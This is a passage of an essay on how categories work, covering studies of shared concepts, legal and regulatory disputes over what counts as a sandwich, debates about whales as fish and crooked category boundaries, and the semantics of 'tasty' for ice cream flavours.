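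Water is philosophers' favourite example of a kind with a hidden essence. In 1994, Barbara Malt compared how much H2O people thought various liquids contained with whether they thought the liquids were water. The two did not match well. People believed that tea and saliva were almost entirely H2O but did not count them as water, yet they did count sewer water and radiator water, which they thought contained much less. They also considered where a liquid came from and what people used it for.

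Names may explain some of this, since "sewer water" contains the word "water". A follower of Putnam could also say that tea is mostly water with something added, and that people have another word for the mixture. But Malt's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary speakers use "water" for whatever contains enough H2O. The results don't bear on whether H2O is a natural kind, which depends on the molecules.

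### How far people share a concept

People who use the same word may have different concepts. When Lawrence Barsalou and his colleagues asked students to rate how typical things were of their categories, the correlation between two students' ratings averaged only 0.50. When students repeated the task, their new ratings correlated with their old ones at 0.92 after an hour and 0.76 after a month. Since random error would have affected both comparisons, at least some of the differences between people must be real.

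Hampton and Alessia Passanisi found the same pattern in Sicily, both when students rated how typical different sports were and when they rated how important different properties were to being a sport. To their surprise, students who agreed about the typical sports were no more likely than others to agree about the important properties. A later study by Hampton and other colleagues asked about membership instead of typicality. It did find a connection, as the properties a person mentioned predicted her own classifications better than somebody else's.

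Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count different versions of a concept. They gave 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. Half answered about animals and half about American politicians. Each person compared 36 pairs with a single target, such as the finch, and saw every pair twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases. The researchers then used a statistical method that grouped people with similar answers. It favoured a small number of groups and allowed for inconsistency in people's answers.

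The method found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. Two people chosen at random had a 14 to 70 per cent chance of belonging to the same group for an animal, and a 13 to 33 per cent chance for a politician. Using a technique that ecologists developed to estimate how many species a survey has missed, the researchers estimated that the wider population has between 6 and 50 versions, depending on the word. In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether adjectives such as "smart" applied to the same animals and politicians, and the number of groups was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but fewer agreed that they are graceful.

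Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of their meaning. This summarizes the results loosely, since one animal had as few as five groups. The conclusion also depends on what counts as a meaning, because two people who disagree about whether finches are more like whales or penguins may still call exactly the same birds finches. The experiment is stronger evidence that people associate different things with a word than that they apply the word to different things.

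The participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. They usually guessed about two thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80 per cent. Most people thought they were in the majority even when hardly anybody shared their answer. This may be why people who argue about whether a hot dog is a sandwich are often surprised that others disagree.

### Different cut-offs or different criteria

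In the chess example, one person accepted the game as a sport because he had a low threshold, and another because she cared more about competition. Nobody could tell from their answers about chess alone which reason each person had. Verheyen and Storms explain in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* (2013) how to distinguish the two reasons using answers about several items.

Suppose everyone decides whether an activity is a sport by how much physical effort it takes, but some people require more effort than others. Hiking takes more effort than darts, so a strict person will reject both, a more lenient one will accept only hiking, and a very lenient one will accept both. If effort is the only criterion, nobody will accept darts and reject hiking. If many people do, they are probably using a different criterion, such as whether the activity has a winner. Given a long list of activities,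 people who share a criterion will rank them in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line, while people with different criteria will rank them in different orders.

Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, used this approach to study changes of mind. Earlier research had found that people gave a minority answer to 17 per cent of questions about categories such as fish and sports, and that they sometimes changed their answers a month later. Verheyen and colleagues asked 60 students in two sessions about 132 pairs of an item and a category, such as chess and sports. Some categories were ordinary, and others served a particular purpose, such as things to rescue from a burning house. The students were often inconsistent about both kinds of category. A statistical analysis attributed several of these inconsistencies to students using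 different criteria in the two sessions.

Some of the students in McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment may have judged by one standard in the first session and another in the second. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets with no clear boundaries, which suggests instead that people are unsure where to stop on a single scale. Agreeing on exactly how much physical effort a category requires would not help people who are undecided about whether effort matters.

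### From concepts to kinds

Hampton distinguishes two ways of studying the concept of a cat. A psychologist can ask a sample of English speakers what they know about cats and treat whatever most of them say as the concept. Under that definition, people can't all be wrong about what a cat is. If we instead consult an encyclopaedia to find out what the word refers to, they could all be wrong, as people once were about whales.

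The experiments all use the first approach, so they can show how people's concepts work and how widely people share them, but not whether a category is a natural kind. If every student had called whales fish, whales would still have been warm-blooded and suckled their young. Unanimous answers also would not make an arbitrary group, such as things that weigh under one kilogram, a natural kind.

Judgements can still provide a clue. The gap between birds and everything else in Hampton's data probably reflects a gap between the animals themselves. But the researchers chose the items on the list. More intermediate cases could have hidden a real cluster, and fewer could have made an arbitrary category look distinct, so checking whether the gap is real requires examining the animals.

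## Sandwiches: a category of made things, and the lines drawn through it

To find out whether sandwiches form a cluster, we have to examine the food, as a zoologist examines birds. A clear case, such as ham on white bread, has bread on the outside and a savoury filling inside. People eat it with their hands as a light meal, and shops sell it ready to eat. These properties regularly occur together in sandwiches, though none of them guarantees the others. A lasagne has a filling between layers of starch, but people eat it with a fork, and a banana is easy to eat by hand but has no bread.

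Sandwiches share many features partly for physical reasons. Bread is dry enough to hold and firm enough to carry a filling, but it can't contain a liquid such as gazpacho. The other reasons are social. Cooks copy recipes, bakers sell loaves already sliced, and shops have shelves, packaging and menus that suit sandwiches. A new filling that sells well spreads quickly, and one that soaks the bread disappears. These pressures keep the typical features of sandwiches together, roughly as Boyd's homeostatic mechanisms do for species.

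Suppose a walker hears that her friend has packed sandwiches for them both. She can infer that they won't need plates, forks or a stove, that the food will keep until lunch, and that it probably contains wheat. She can't tell whether it contains meat. The category supports several useful inferences, though each has exceptions. Sandwiches are a far less projectible category than gold, but much more projectible than things that weigh under a kilogram. Most of the inferences also hold for a hot dog, although it doesn't keep as well.

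Some philosophers object that no category of made things can be a real kind. Soavi (2009), in *Antirealism and Artefact Kinds*, criticises David Wiggins's argument that real kinds need clear principles of individuation, which artefacts lack. These principles tell us what counts as one member of a kind and when it is still the same one. Nobody can say how much of a sandwich a cook may replace before it becomes a different sandwich, but some natural things raise the same difficulty. It is unclear, for example, whether a grove of aspens that grew from a single root system is one tree or many. Thomasson (2003) argues that realists need to believe only that some things and kinds are independent of human minds, so they can accept artefacts and institutions as well.

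### Copies and intentions

The philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of kinds suits sandwiches better than the chemists' model does. In *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000), she distinguishes eternal kinds, such as gold, from historical kinds. Gold atoms behave alike because they have the same structure, even if they share no history, whereas members of a historical kind are alike because of historical connections between them. Millikan describes three such connections, which often occur together: the members may be copies of one another or of a common model, arise in response to the same continuing environment, or serve a function that leads to more of them being produced.

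Sandwiches have all three. A café's bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich is a copy of earlier ones. It suits the standard loaves and short lunch breaks that many cafés have to work with. It feeds people in a hurry, so they buy it and the café makes another. We can therefore explain why the walker's inferences work without supposing that sandwiches have a hidden essence.

However, the category's history doesn't give it a clear boundary. The Chinese *roujiamo*, chopped meat in a split flatbread, closely resembles a sandwich but comes from a separate line of copying. On Millikan's account, the likeness alone doesn't put it in the same kind as the ham sandwich. Lines of copying also merge. A shop may take the tortilla from a burrito and the filling from a club sandwich and call the result a wrap, which then descends from both.

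In *Intention, History, and Artifact Concepts* (1996), the psychologist Paul Bloom proposes that people count an object as a chair if the best explanation of its appearance and possible uses is that somebody set out to make the same kind of thing as existing chairs and succeeded. His account therefore includes a chair that nobody ever sits on and excludes a flat rock that makes a good seat. According to the philosopher Tim Juvshik, the idea that makers' intentions at least partly constitute the essences of artefacts is also prominent in philosophy.

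Bloom's account deals well with accidents. If a slice of ham falls off a conveyor belt and lands between two slices of bread, nobody has made a sandwich yet. The account helps less with the hot dog. The vendor's intention can settle that she is making a hot dog, but not whether hot dogs are the same kind of thing as existing sandwiches, which is the question in dispute. If her opinion decided it, and the vendor across the road disagreed with her, two identical hot dogs would belong to different kinds.

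### Bottles in three languages

The psychologists Steven Sloman and Barbara Malt doubt that there are stable artefact kinds for makers to intend. In *Artifacts Are Not Ascribed Essences, Nor Are They Treated as Belonging to Kinds* (2003), they argue that people group artefacts differently depending on whether they are naming them, judging how similar they are, or reasoning about what they can do, so no single category underlies all three tasks.

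Some of their evidence came from *Knowing versus Naming* (1999), an earlier study by Malt, Sloman and colleagues. Speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese named 60 ordinary containers, such as bottles and jars, and also sorted them by similarity. The three groups sorted the containers in much the same way, but objects that shared a name in one language often had different names in another. If the English word "bottle" simply recorded a kind that everyone recognised, the names should have matched across languages as well as the sorting did.

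This is good evidence against assuming that a word covers all and only the members of one kind. It is weaker evidence that the containers have no structure of their own, because people who disagreed about the names agreed about which objects were alike. They may have recognised the same similarities but drawn the boundaries between names in different places.

The same thing happens with sandwiches in a single language. A customer asking which of a café's sandwiches contain nuts wants to hear about the wraps too, while a cook buttering bread for forty sandwiches doesn't count them. Both would call ham between two slices a sandwich. Sloman and Malt can fairly reply that agreement about clear cases doesn't amount to one stable category that decides every case, but the account of naturalness as a matter of degree doesn't require one. On that account, sandwiches seem to be a modestly natural category,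 with gradual boundaries that overlap those of several other kinds of filled bread.

### Structure against tradition

People who want a firmer answer usually offer a definition. One common type defines a sandwich by structure, as a filling between two pieces of bread or inside a split roll. Another defines it by tradition, as anything cooks make and sell as part of the line of dishes that began with earlier sandwiches. The table below applies both definitions to four foods, and they clearly give the same answer only for the burrito.

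| Food | By structure | By tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Hot dog | Yes: a sausage in a split roll | Unclear: it serves the same purpose, but sellers usually list it separately |
| Burrito | No: one tortilla, wrapped around the filling | No: it comes from a Mexican line of its own |
| Open sandwich | No: only one slice | Usually yes, though the Danish version has a separate history |
| Ice cream sandwich | Only if wafers count as bread | Doubtful: makers copied the shape and the name, but it is a dessert |

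Widening the structural definition of a sandwich to admit one disputed food also admits others, so the definition is less exact than it looks. If we count wafers as bread to admit the ice cream sandwich, we also admit cream-filled biscuits. If we drop the requirement for two pieces to admit the open sandwich, we also admit buttered toast. If we replace "between" with "inside", we admit both the burrito and the calzone.

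Tradition has the opposite weakness of being flexible enough to support almost any answer. The ice cream sandwich copies the ham sandwich's shape and the hot dog copies its use, so someone still has to decide which kind of copying makes something a sandwich.

Defining a sandwich by its structure helps people predict whether the filling will fall out, and defining it by tradition helps them predict which shops sell it and when people eat it. We have no reason to expect one boundary to work equally well for both predictions.

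### Leases, taxes and the top of the bun

Courts and agencies sometimes have to decide what counts as a sandwich, because money or permission may depend on the answer. The best-known case is the Massachusetts Superior Court's *White City Shopping Center v. PR Restaurants, LLC* (2006). PR Restaurants ran a Panera Bread café in a shopping centre in Shrewsbury. Its lease barred the landlord from letting space to most other restaurants likely to make more than 10 per cent of their sales from sandwiches. When the landlord let a unit to a franchisee of Qdoba, a Mexican-style chain, PR argued that burritos, tacos and quesadillas were sandwiches and asked for an injunction.

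Judge Jeffrey Locke refused. His full opinion is in a reader's comment on a blog post by the food journalist Thorn, *Is plagiarism the sincerest form of flattery?* (2006). The lease didn't define "sandwiches", so the judge used the word's ordinary meaning. He quoted a Webster's dictionary that defines a sandwich as "two thin pieces of bread" with a thin layer between them, and noted that a burrito typically has a single tortilla. Fast Casual's *Panera loses lawsuit to Qdoba over lease issue* (2006) reported that he also relied on a chef and a former agriculture official, though the opinion mentions expert affidavits only in a footnote.

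Read strictly, the dictionary definition also excludes a thick sandwich and a submarine roll cut along one side. But the judge had other reasons for his decision. PR had written the clause and knew there were Mexican-style restaurants nearby, yet it never brought up burritos in months of negotiation. He was deciding what two businesses had agreed to, so what both would have understood by "sandwich" mattered more than where the best boundary between foods lies.

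A dispute in Fort Wayne, Indiana, went the other way. According to WISH-TV's *Indiana judge rules tacos, burritos are sandwiches*, the developer Martin Quintana made written promises in 2019 to win the neighbours' support for rezoning a site. One allowed a restaurant that mainly sold "made-to-order" or "subway-style" sandwiches. It named Subway as an example and ruled out McDonald's, Arby's and Wendy's, along with drive-throughs, outdoor seating and alcohol. Quintana later planned to open a branch of The Famous Taco there. The neighbours worked out an amendment that, according to Syracuse Law Review's *Are Burritos Sandwiches*, would have made an exception only for this restaurant, but the city's plan commission refused to approve it.

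Quintana sued. Judge Craig Bobay found that the commission had acted correctly (Indiana Public Media, 2024), but also ruled that the restaurant needed no amendment, because tacos and burritos are "Mexican style sandwiches" and the promise wasn't limited to American sandwiches.

Arby's is known for its roast beef sandwiches, so the people who drafted the promise can't have cared only about whether a restaurant sold sandwiches. They wanted to keep out traditional fast food. A taco restaurant that makes food to order and has no drive-through resembles Subway in the ways that mattered to them. Bobay's result is therefore easier to defend than his remark about tacos.

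Tax officials define sandwiches even more broadly. The New York State Department of Taxation and Finance's *Sandwiches* (2019) includes burritos, hot dogs, gyros, open-faced sandwiches and even a buttered roll, "regardless of the filling or number of layers". This definition suits the officials' aim of taxing food that a seller has prepared, though it would be strange in a cookbook. The state's regulation on the *Sale of food and drink* taxes everything that restaurants and similar establishments sell, whatever its shape.

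A Buffalo deli sold platters of sliced meat, cheese, toppings and rolls for customers to assemble at home. Its owner argued that these were only ingredients. The Sales Tax Institute's *New York Tax Tribunal Confirms Sales Tax is due on Party Platters* reports that the state had billed him for $12,579.62 and that the legal question was how much preparation the seller had done. The case could therefore be decided without settling whether an unassembled sandwich is a sandwich.

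The federal government divides sandwiches between two agencies. According to Canavan's (2022) presentation on meat labelling, the Department of Agriculture generally inspects foods made with at least 3 per cent raw meat or 2 per cent cooked meat. But its inspection service, FSIS, does not ordinarily cover closed sandwiches, which it defines as ready-to-serve, hand-held products with meat or poultry between two slices of bread, a biscuit or a bun. The Food and Drug Administration handles those, while the Department of Agriculture handles open sandwiches with meat, so adding the top of the bun changes which agency is responsible.

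The rule is less arbitrary than it sounds, because the Federal Meat Inspection Act permits exemptions for foods that consumers have not historically regarded as products of the meat industry. But it doesn't suit every purpose. *Why USDA Needs a New Program to Export Sandwiches to Canada* (Food Safety News, 2015) describes a special programme under which the Department of Agriculture would take on some closed sandwiches for export. Under labelling policy, a fajita rolled in a flour tortilla can be a "sandwich-like" product, and 15 per cent of its contents must be strips of cooked meat.

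A burrito is not a sandwich under a lease in Shrewsbury, but it is one under a zoning promise in Fort Wayne and a tax bulletin in Albany. The officials all knew that a burrito is a filling wrapped in a single tortilla, but they were answering different questions. In Shrewsbury the question was what two companies had agreed to, in Fort Wayne it was what sort of restaurant the neighbours would accept, and in Albany it was which sales to tax.

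A ruling can still be wrong. Locke held that people don't commonly understand "sandwich" to include tacos, and Bobay held that tacos are a style of sandwich. If both were describing ordinary English, at least one of them overstated his case. That error would be about how people use the word, so one could find it by surveying speakers but not by examining tacos more closely.

### King Solomon's fish

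The essayist Scott Alexander thinks much the same is true of categories in general. In *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014), he discusses people who mock the Bible for calling a whale a fish, and imagines explaining the mistake to King Solomon. The Hebrew word *dag* covers the finned creatures of the sea, and *behemah* covers beasts on land. Solomon has a separate ministry for each, because one needs ships and the other needs pasture. He could accept that whales breathe air and suckle their young and still have no use for a ministry that deals with all mammals.

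Alexander concludes that "an alternative categorization system is not an error". He compares categories to national borders, which people draw for many reasons. Turkey, for example, owned a small plot of land inside Syria because it contained the tomb of an ancestor of the Ottoman sultans. A map that shows the plot as Turkish isn't wrong about the geography. Alexander applied the argument mainly to transgender people, whose own account of their gender he thought others should accept. Much of the later dispute has been about that case, but we can discuss the general question using only the example of the whale.

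Biology supports the mockers less than they suppose. In June 2021 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on Twitter that it takes staggering contortions to deny that dolphins are fish (quoted in Zack Davis's *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*). Soares pointed out that if "fish" must name a complete branch of the family tree, then mammals are fish too. Lungfish share a more recent ancestor with mammals than with trout, so any complete branch that contains both lungfish and trout also contains whales, camels and people. Biologists can exclude whales from the fish only by using a criterion besides descent, such as gills.

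John Dupré, whose promiscuous realism allows for many equally real classifications, goes further in The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*. He doubts that biology can show whether the everyday exclusion of whales from fish is right or wrong. He thinks that whales were fish when people used the word to include them, that people changed their minds for bad reasons, and that whales are no longer fish because almost all educated people are now sure they aren't. His claim is about which animals the everyday word covers.

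Davis accepts part of this. Dolphins cluster with fish if we look at body shape and habitat, and with other mammals if we look at their organs and how they reproduce. He sees no contradiction between the two groupings. Which properties we look at can depend on what we want to know.

He illustrates the point with "poison". A chemist who had never heard of human beings would see no reason to group cyanide with hemlock. People group them because both can kill us, and the category would be different for dogs, which can die from eating chocolate. So we have the category because we want to stay alive, but we can't choose whether cyanide belongs in it.

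### The price of a crooked boundary

Davis objects to comparing categories with borders. A country's border settles which police force has authority over a piece of land, but a category also lets people make predictions. Somebody who hears "there's a dolphin" expects fins, a tail and a need to breathe air, because the animals called dolphins have had those features before. If speakers move the category's boundary, they also change what listeners can safely infer from the word.

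He uses a small calculation to show that some boundaries are better for this than others. Suppose somebody picks a whole number from 1 to 8 at random, and a listener has to guess it. Her best guess is the average, 4.5, which gives an average squared error of 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces the error only to 5, while learning whether it is in the lower or upper half reduces it to 1.25. Both labels rule out half the numbers, so each carries one bit of information, but the second is far more useful for estimating the number because it groups numbers that are close together.

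Davis grants that "odd or even" would be the better label for somebody who needs to split the number into two equal piles. What counts as close depends on the listener's purpose, and once that is settled, the better label can be found by arithmetic.

His longer example is a factory that sorts blue, egg-shaped objects containing the metal vanadium from red cubes that contain none. A drill further down the line relies on the labels. Without labels, the average squared error in guessing an object's properties is about 13.63. Labels that follow the two clusters reduce it to 1.38. If the factory pays its supplier $2 for each object labelled "egg" and $1 for each labelled "cube", an engineer who programs the sorter and owns a share of the supplier can earn more by stretching "egg" to include some cubes. This raises the error to 4.12, and the mislabelled cubes wear out the drill.

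Davis thinks most crooked boundaries arise this way. If a boundary makes predictions worse, he looks for someone who benefits from the bad predictions. In his view, adopting a category that misplaces 5 per cent of things is much the same as keeping the old category and reserving the right to lie about it 5 per cent of the time.

A reader of Davis's argument objected that an open change of meaning deceives nobody, because if the engineer publishes his new boundary, the people who run the drill can allow for it. Davis replied that a known liar's listeners can make allowances too. Publishing the boundary prevents the deception but not the loss of information. The factory error of 4.12 already assumes a listener who knows exactly where the crooked boundary runs, and she still gets less information than the straight boundary would have given her. A listener who thinks the old boundary still applies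 is worse off, because she confidently draws false conclusions.

Another critic pointed out that words do more than help people predict. If a man whose legal name is George asks his friends to call him Fred, they have a good reason to do so, even though the name may mislead someone who later looks for his birth certificate. Names are an easy case, because nobody infers much from "Fred", but the example shows that other considerations can justify a small loss of accuracy.

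Alexander and Davis both accept that people's purposes can properly affect where a boundary goes and that no choice of words changes the facts about whales. They disagree about whether the effects of using a word can be a reason for drawing its boundary in a particular place. Alexander thinks they can, and he includes comfort and the avoidance of conflict among those effects. Davis holds that the reasons must come from the things being sorted and from what somebody needs to know about them, and that drawing the boundary for any other reason makes the word less accurate and leaves some listener worse off.

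### A law about hot dogs

The hot dog is a good test of this difference because competent speakers disagree about it even when they know all the facts. A state that taxes sandwiches might add a sentence to its tax law: "For the purposes of this tax, a hot dog in a bun is a sandwich." The legislators would be choosing this boundary entirely for its effects, to raise revenue and end arguments between inspectors and stallholders.

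Ordinary usage didn't settle the case, so the law doesn't replace a better answer. Stallholders can also use it to find out whether to charge the tax, which is what they need to know. This fits Alexander's view easily. Davis can accept the law too, since people want to predict tax liability and can now do so perfectly from the word. The two disagree only when somebody uses the tax category to predict something else.

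Suppose a town's tax law counts hot dogs as sandwiches, and the town sells 1,000 undisputed sandwiches a day, 20 of which contain sausage. A dietitian who reads the tax records and assumes that "sandwich" excludes hot dogs will expect 2 per cent of the entries to involve sausage. If the town also sells 50 hot dogs a day, the true figure is 70 out of 1,050, or 6.7 per cent. If it has a baseball stadium and sells 1,000 hot dogs a day, the figure is 1,020 out of 2,000, or 51 per cent. The same rule causes a much larger error in the second case because hot dogs are half of sales. Knowing about the rule would stop the dietitian from trusting her 2 per cent, but she would still need the number of hot dogs sold to work out the right figure.

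Davis's warning therefore applies to a law of this kind when someone uses its definition in another context. PR Restaurants tried this in the Panera case. It cited a ruling in which the Court of International Trade had treated corn taco shells as bread to set a tariff, and argued that if a tortilla is bread, a tortilla with a filling is a sandwich. Judge Locke replied that the trade court had used a commercial meaning of "bread", while the lease called for the ordinary one.

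Legislators can also redefine a word to cover things clearly outside its ordinary meaning. California's Fish and Game Code defines "fish" to include invertebrates, and in 2022 a state appeals court held that this allowed officials to protect bumble bees under the state's endangered species law. The judges knew that a bee is not a fish in ordinary English, and a person who saw only the word "fish" in a list of protected animals would not expect it to include bees.

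## Tasty ice cream flavours: categories that change with context

Which ice cream flavours count as tasty depends on who is eating and what the shop has. This category changes much more easily than "fish", which California needed a statute to extend to bumble bees. In the Danish Technological Institute's *The Taste of Ice Cream*, families rated chocolate and vanilla the most appetising of several flavours and liquorice the least, but other people seek liquorice out.

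This seems to threaten the category more than a few borderline cases would, because no flavour has to be tasty to everyone. By contrast, the same things count as gold for everybody, and even people who argue about hot dogs agree that ham on white bread is a sandwich.

### A rule with three inputs

The variation is more orderly than it looks, because we can treat "tasty ice cream flavour" as a rule for picking out a set of flavours. The rule needs a taster, a comparison class (the flavours she is judging among) and a threshold for how much liking is enough. One way to write it is

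T(*j*, *C*, *k*) = { *x* in *C* : *s*(*j*, *x*) ≥ *m*(*j*, *C*) + *k* }.

Here *s*(*j*, *x*) is how much taster *j* likes flavour *x*, and *m*(*j*, *C*) is her average liking for all the flavours in *C*. The formula gives the set of flavours in *C* that she rates at least *k* above that average.

The table applies the rule to two tasters, Nina and Owen, who score four flavours out of 10. The numbers are invented.

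| Taster | Vanilla | Pistachio | Chocolate | Liquorice | Average | Tasty if *k* = 0 | Tasty if *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 5.5 | Vanilla, pistachio, chocolate | Pistachio, chocolate |
| Owen | 5 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5.5 | Chocolate, liquorice | Liquorice |

One rule produces four different sets, though neither taster's scores change. Vanilla drops off Nina's list in the last column only because the standard rises from 5.5 to 6.5.

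Changing the comparison class can have the same effect. Suppose *k* is 1 and the shop runs out of pistachio. Nina's average for the remaining flavours is about 4.7, so the standard falls to about 5.7 and vanilla, at 6, now counts as tasty. When the pistachio comes back, vanilla no longer counts as tasty, although she likes it as much as before.

The word "I" is a more familiar example of a fixed rule with a changing result. The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished a word's *character*, the rule that speakers learn, from what the word refers to on a given occasion. The rule for "I" is that it refers to whoever is speaking, so the person it refers to changes with the speaker, but nobody concludes that English speakers disagree about its meaning.

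The formula simplifies people's preferences. Because each flavour has a fixed score, adding a tub to the counter can change which flavours pass but never the order in which Nina ranks them. People's real rankings sometimes do change with the options. Giallanza, Rogers and Cohen, in *An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control, Part 2*, describe an older finding about which city is most similar to London. Most people chose York when the other options were Paris and Berlin, but most chose Paris when the other options were Liverpool and York. A fixed measure of similarity to London could not rank York above Paris in one list and below it in the other.

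Giallanza and colleagues explain such reversals with a neural network that infers a context from the items that appear together, then gives more weight to the properties that matter in that context. A raven is normally more like a robin than like a skunk, but a painter arranging colours might put it with the skunk. A second nut flavour on the counter might similarly change how much Nina cares about nuttiness. Her scores would then have to depend on *C* as well as on the flavour.

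### Where the threshold comes from

Linguists call words like "tall", "expensive" and "tasty" *gradable adjectives*. On a common analysis, which Christopher Kennedy has developed in detail, such an adjective places things on a scale, and a thing is tall or tasty if it reaches a standard on that scale.

Kennedy distinguishes two ways of setting the standard. An *absolute* adjective uses an end point of its scale as the standard. A towel is wet if there is any water on it, and a glass is full when no more will fit. A *relative* adjective such as "tall" has no usable end point, so its standard depends on the comparison class. We can tell the two apart with comparatives. A towel that is wetter than another must be wet, but a man can be taller than his brother without being tall. "Tasty" behaves like "tall", since Nina can find the vanilla tastier than the liquorice on a day when she wouldn't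 call either tasty.

Kennedy holds that a relative adjective applies only to things that stand out from the comparison class, which is roughly what a positive *k* requires. Speakers rarely state their *k*, but listeners seem to understand them anyway.

Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman propose that listeners work out a likely threshold by considering why the speaker used the word "tasty". If almost every flavour counted as tasty, a listener would learn little from hearing one called tasty, so the speaker would have little reason to say it. If hardly any flavour counted, the word would be informative, but the speaker could seldom use it truthfully. The most plausible thresholds are somewhere in between.

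A small invented example shows the calculation. Suppose that a person's scores for the flavours in a shop run from 1 to 5, and that 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent of the flavours get each score. Let *q* be the share that reach a given threshold. A speaker describing one of these can call it tasty or say nothing, and in this simplified version of the model she says "tasty" with probability

1 / (1 + (2*q*)⁴).

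The 2 represents the effort of speaking, and the 4 represents how consistently she chooses the more useful option. A listener with no prior opinion about the threshold multiplies this probability by *q*, the chance that a flavour passes it, and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

| Threshold | Flavours that pass | Chance the speaker calls one of them tasty | Listener's probability for this threshold |
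|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6% | 9% |
| 2 | 90% | 9% | 12% |
| 3 | 70% | 21% | 22% |
| 4 | 30% | 89% | 41% |
| 5 | 10% | Over 99% | 15% |

The most likely threshold for "tasty" is 4, one point above the average score. Hearing "tasty" also raises the listener's best guess about the flavour's score from 3 to about 4. If every flavour in the shop scored a point higher, the most likely threshold would also be a point higher. So the standard can change with the comparison class without anyone agreeing on it. But the listener still thinks several thresholds are possible after hearing the word, which is one explanation of why "tasty" is vague.

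### Nina and Owen disagree about liquorice

Owen finishes his cone and says, "Liquorice is tasty." Nina says, "No, it isn't." They seem to contradict each other, but neither has misjudged the flavour or lacks any information about it. Theories of "tasty" have to explain both the apparent contradiction and the apparent lack of error.

*Contextualists* hold that the sentence leaves out a taster, whom the context supplies. In the simplest version, Owen means that liquorice is tasty to him, Nina means that it is not tasty to her, and both are right. But then they don't contradict each other, just as two people don't when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not", so it is hard to explain why Nina says "no".

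A contextualist can say instead that they are both talking about what is tasty to the two of them, or to people in general. That restores the contradiction, but it means at least one of them is mistaken. It also means Owen should hesitate to say whether liquorice is tasty until he knows what other people think of it, and people don't usually check others' opinions before calling a food tasty.

On Peter Lasersohn's 2005 account, Owen affirms and Nina denies the same claim, but its truth is relative to a judge. Liquorice is tasty relative to Owen but not relative to Nina. John MacFarlane developed a stronger *relativism*, in which the truth of the claim depends on the tastes of whoever is assessing it. Nina should therefore use her own score of 1 and call Owen's remark false, while Owen should use his 8 and call it true.

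MacFarlane's best evidence is that people sometimes take back what they said about taste. Suppose Owen loses his taste for liquorice. If somebody reminds him that he used to call it tasty, he may well say that he was wrong. Simple contextualism predicts that he should stand by the remark, since liquorice was tasty to him when he said it. On MacFarlane's view, Owen's present tastes determine whether the old remark is true, so he is right to withdraw it. But I suspect many speakers could also say, "It was tasty to me then."

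Contextualists can also reply that a disagreement need not be about a fact. Nina and Owen may disagree about which tub to buy, or about how high the standard for "tasty" should be, even if each accepts everything the other says about their own reactions. In some uses, "tasty" clearly means tasty to someone the speaker doesn't name. When a cat empties its bowl and its owner says the new food must be tasty, she means tasty to the cat, and she would be surprised if a guest tried some and contradicted her.

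Both sides can accept the formula, but they disagree about whether the speaker or the person assessing the speaker's claim determines the value of *j*. Either way, the formula gives the same set for a given taster, so the dispute has little bearing on whether the category is natural.

### Diet foods and burning houses

Psychologists study a wider group of categories that serve people's purposes. Barsalou (1983) examined *ad hoc categories*, which people make up when they need them, such as things to save from a burning house. Children, photograph albums and passports have little in common except that people would hate to lose them and can carry them out. Later writers often use the broader term *goal-derived categories*, which also covers familiar categories such as foods to eat on a diet.

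Ad hoc categories, such as things to save from a fire, cut across the groups of properties that tend to occur together in the world. Birds' feathers, beaks and wings form such a group, but no similar group connects a child with a passport. Yet Barsalou found that typicality varies as markedly in ad hoc categories as in common ones. For instance, a child is a better example of something to save from a fire than a toaster is. Typicality is therefore poor evidence that a category is natural, since people also find it in categories they have just invented.

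A typical bird is usually close to the average bird in size, shape and habits, but the best examples of a goal-derived category, such as diet foods, tend to be those closest to an *ideal*. For diet foods the ideal is zero calories, which hardly any food reaches. If four diet foods contain 30, 50, 60 and 100 calories, the third is exactly average, but the first is the best diet food. Barsalou (1985) found that closeness to an ideal predicted typicality in goal-derived categories better than closeness to the average did.

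"Tasty ice cream flavour" follows the same pattern. At the lower threshold, Nina's tasty flavours score 6, 7 and 8. Chocolate matches the average of 7, but pistachio is the best example. People can also judge flavours by a standard other than pleasure, depending on their goals. In the tasting by the Danish Technological Institute, people judging for cafés rated chocolate and liquorice as less summer-like than the berry flavours. A café owner choosing a summer menu might therefore pass over a flavour that her customers find delicious.

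Categories that do not serve a goal can also have ideals. People rate vegetables partly by how nutritious they are, and Elizabeth Lynch and colleagues found that tree experts judged how good an example a tree was by ideals rather than by averages. This does not make trees an arbitrary group. An ideal shows that people's interests affect how they rank a category's members, but the members may still resemble one another for reasons unrelated to those interests.

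### Smoked salmon ice cream

In *The role of expectancy in sensory and hedonic evaluation* (2008), the psychologist Martin Yeomans, the chef Heston Blumenthal and colleagues changed only what people thought they were eating. They served a frozen mixture that was 18.5 per cent smoked salmon but looked like ordinary fruit ice cream.

In the first of three experiments, people who tasted a frozen fish-flavoured food under the name "ice cream" strongly disliked it, while those who tasted it as a "frozen savoury mousse" found it acceptable. The first group also rated it as saltier and more savoury. A second experiment produced the same results and included a third group, whose label gave no information about the flavour. This group also found the food acceptable, so the dislike seems to have come from the words "ice cream" and not from a lack of warning about the fish. In the third experiment,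 people reported their expectations before tasting, and those who saw the ice cream label expected something sweet and fruity.

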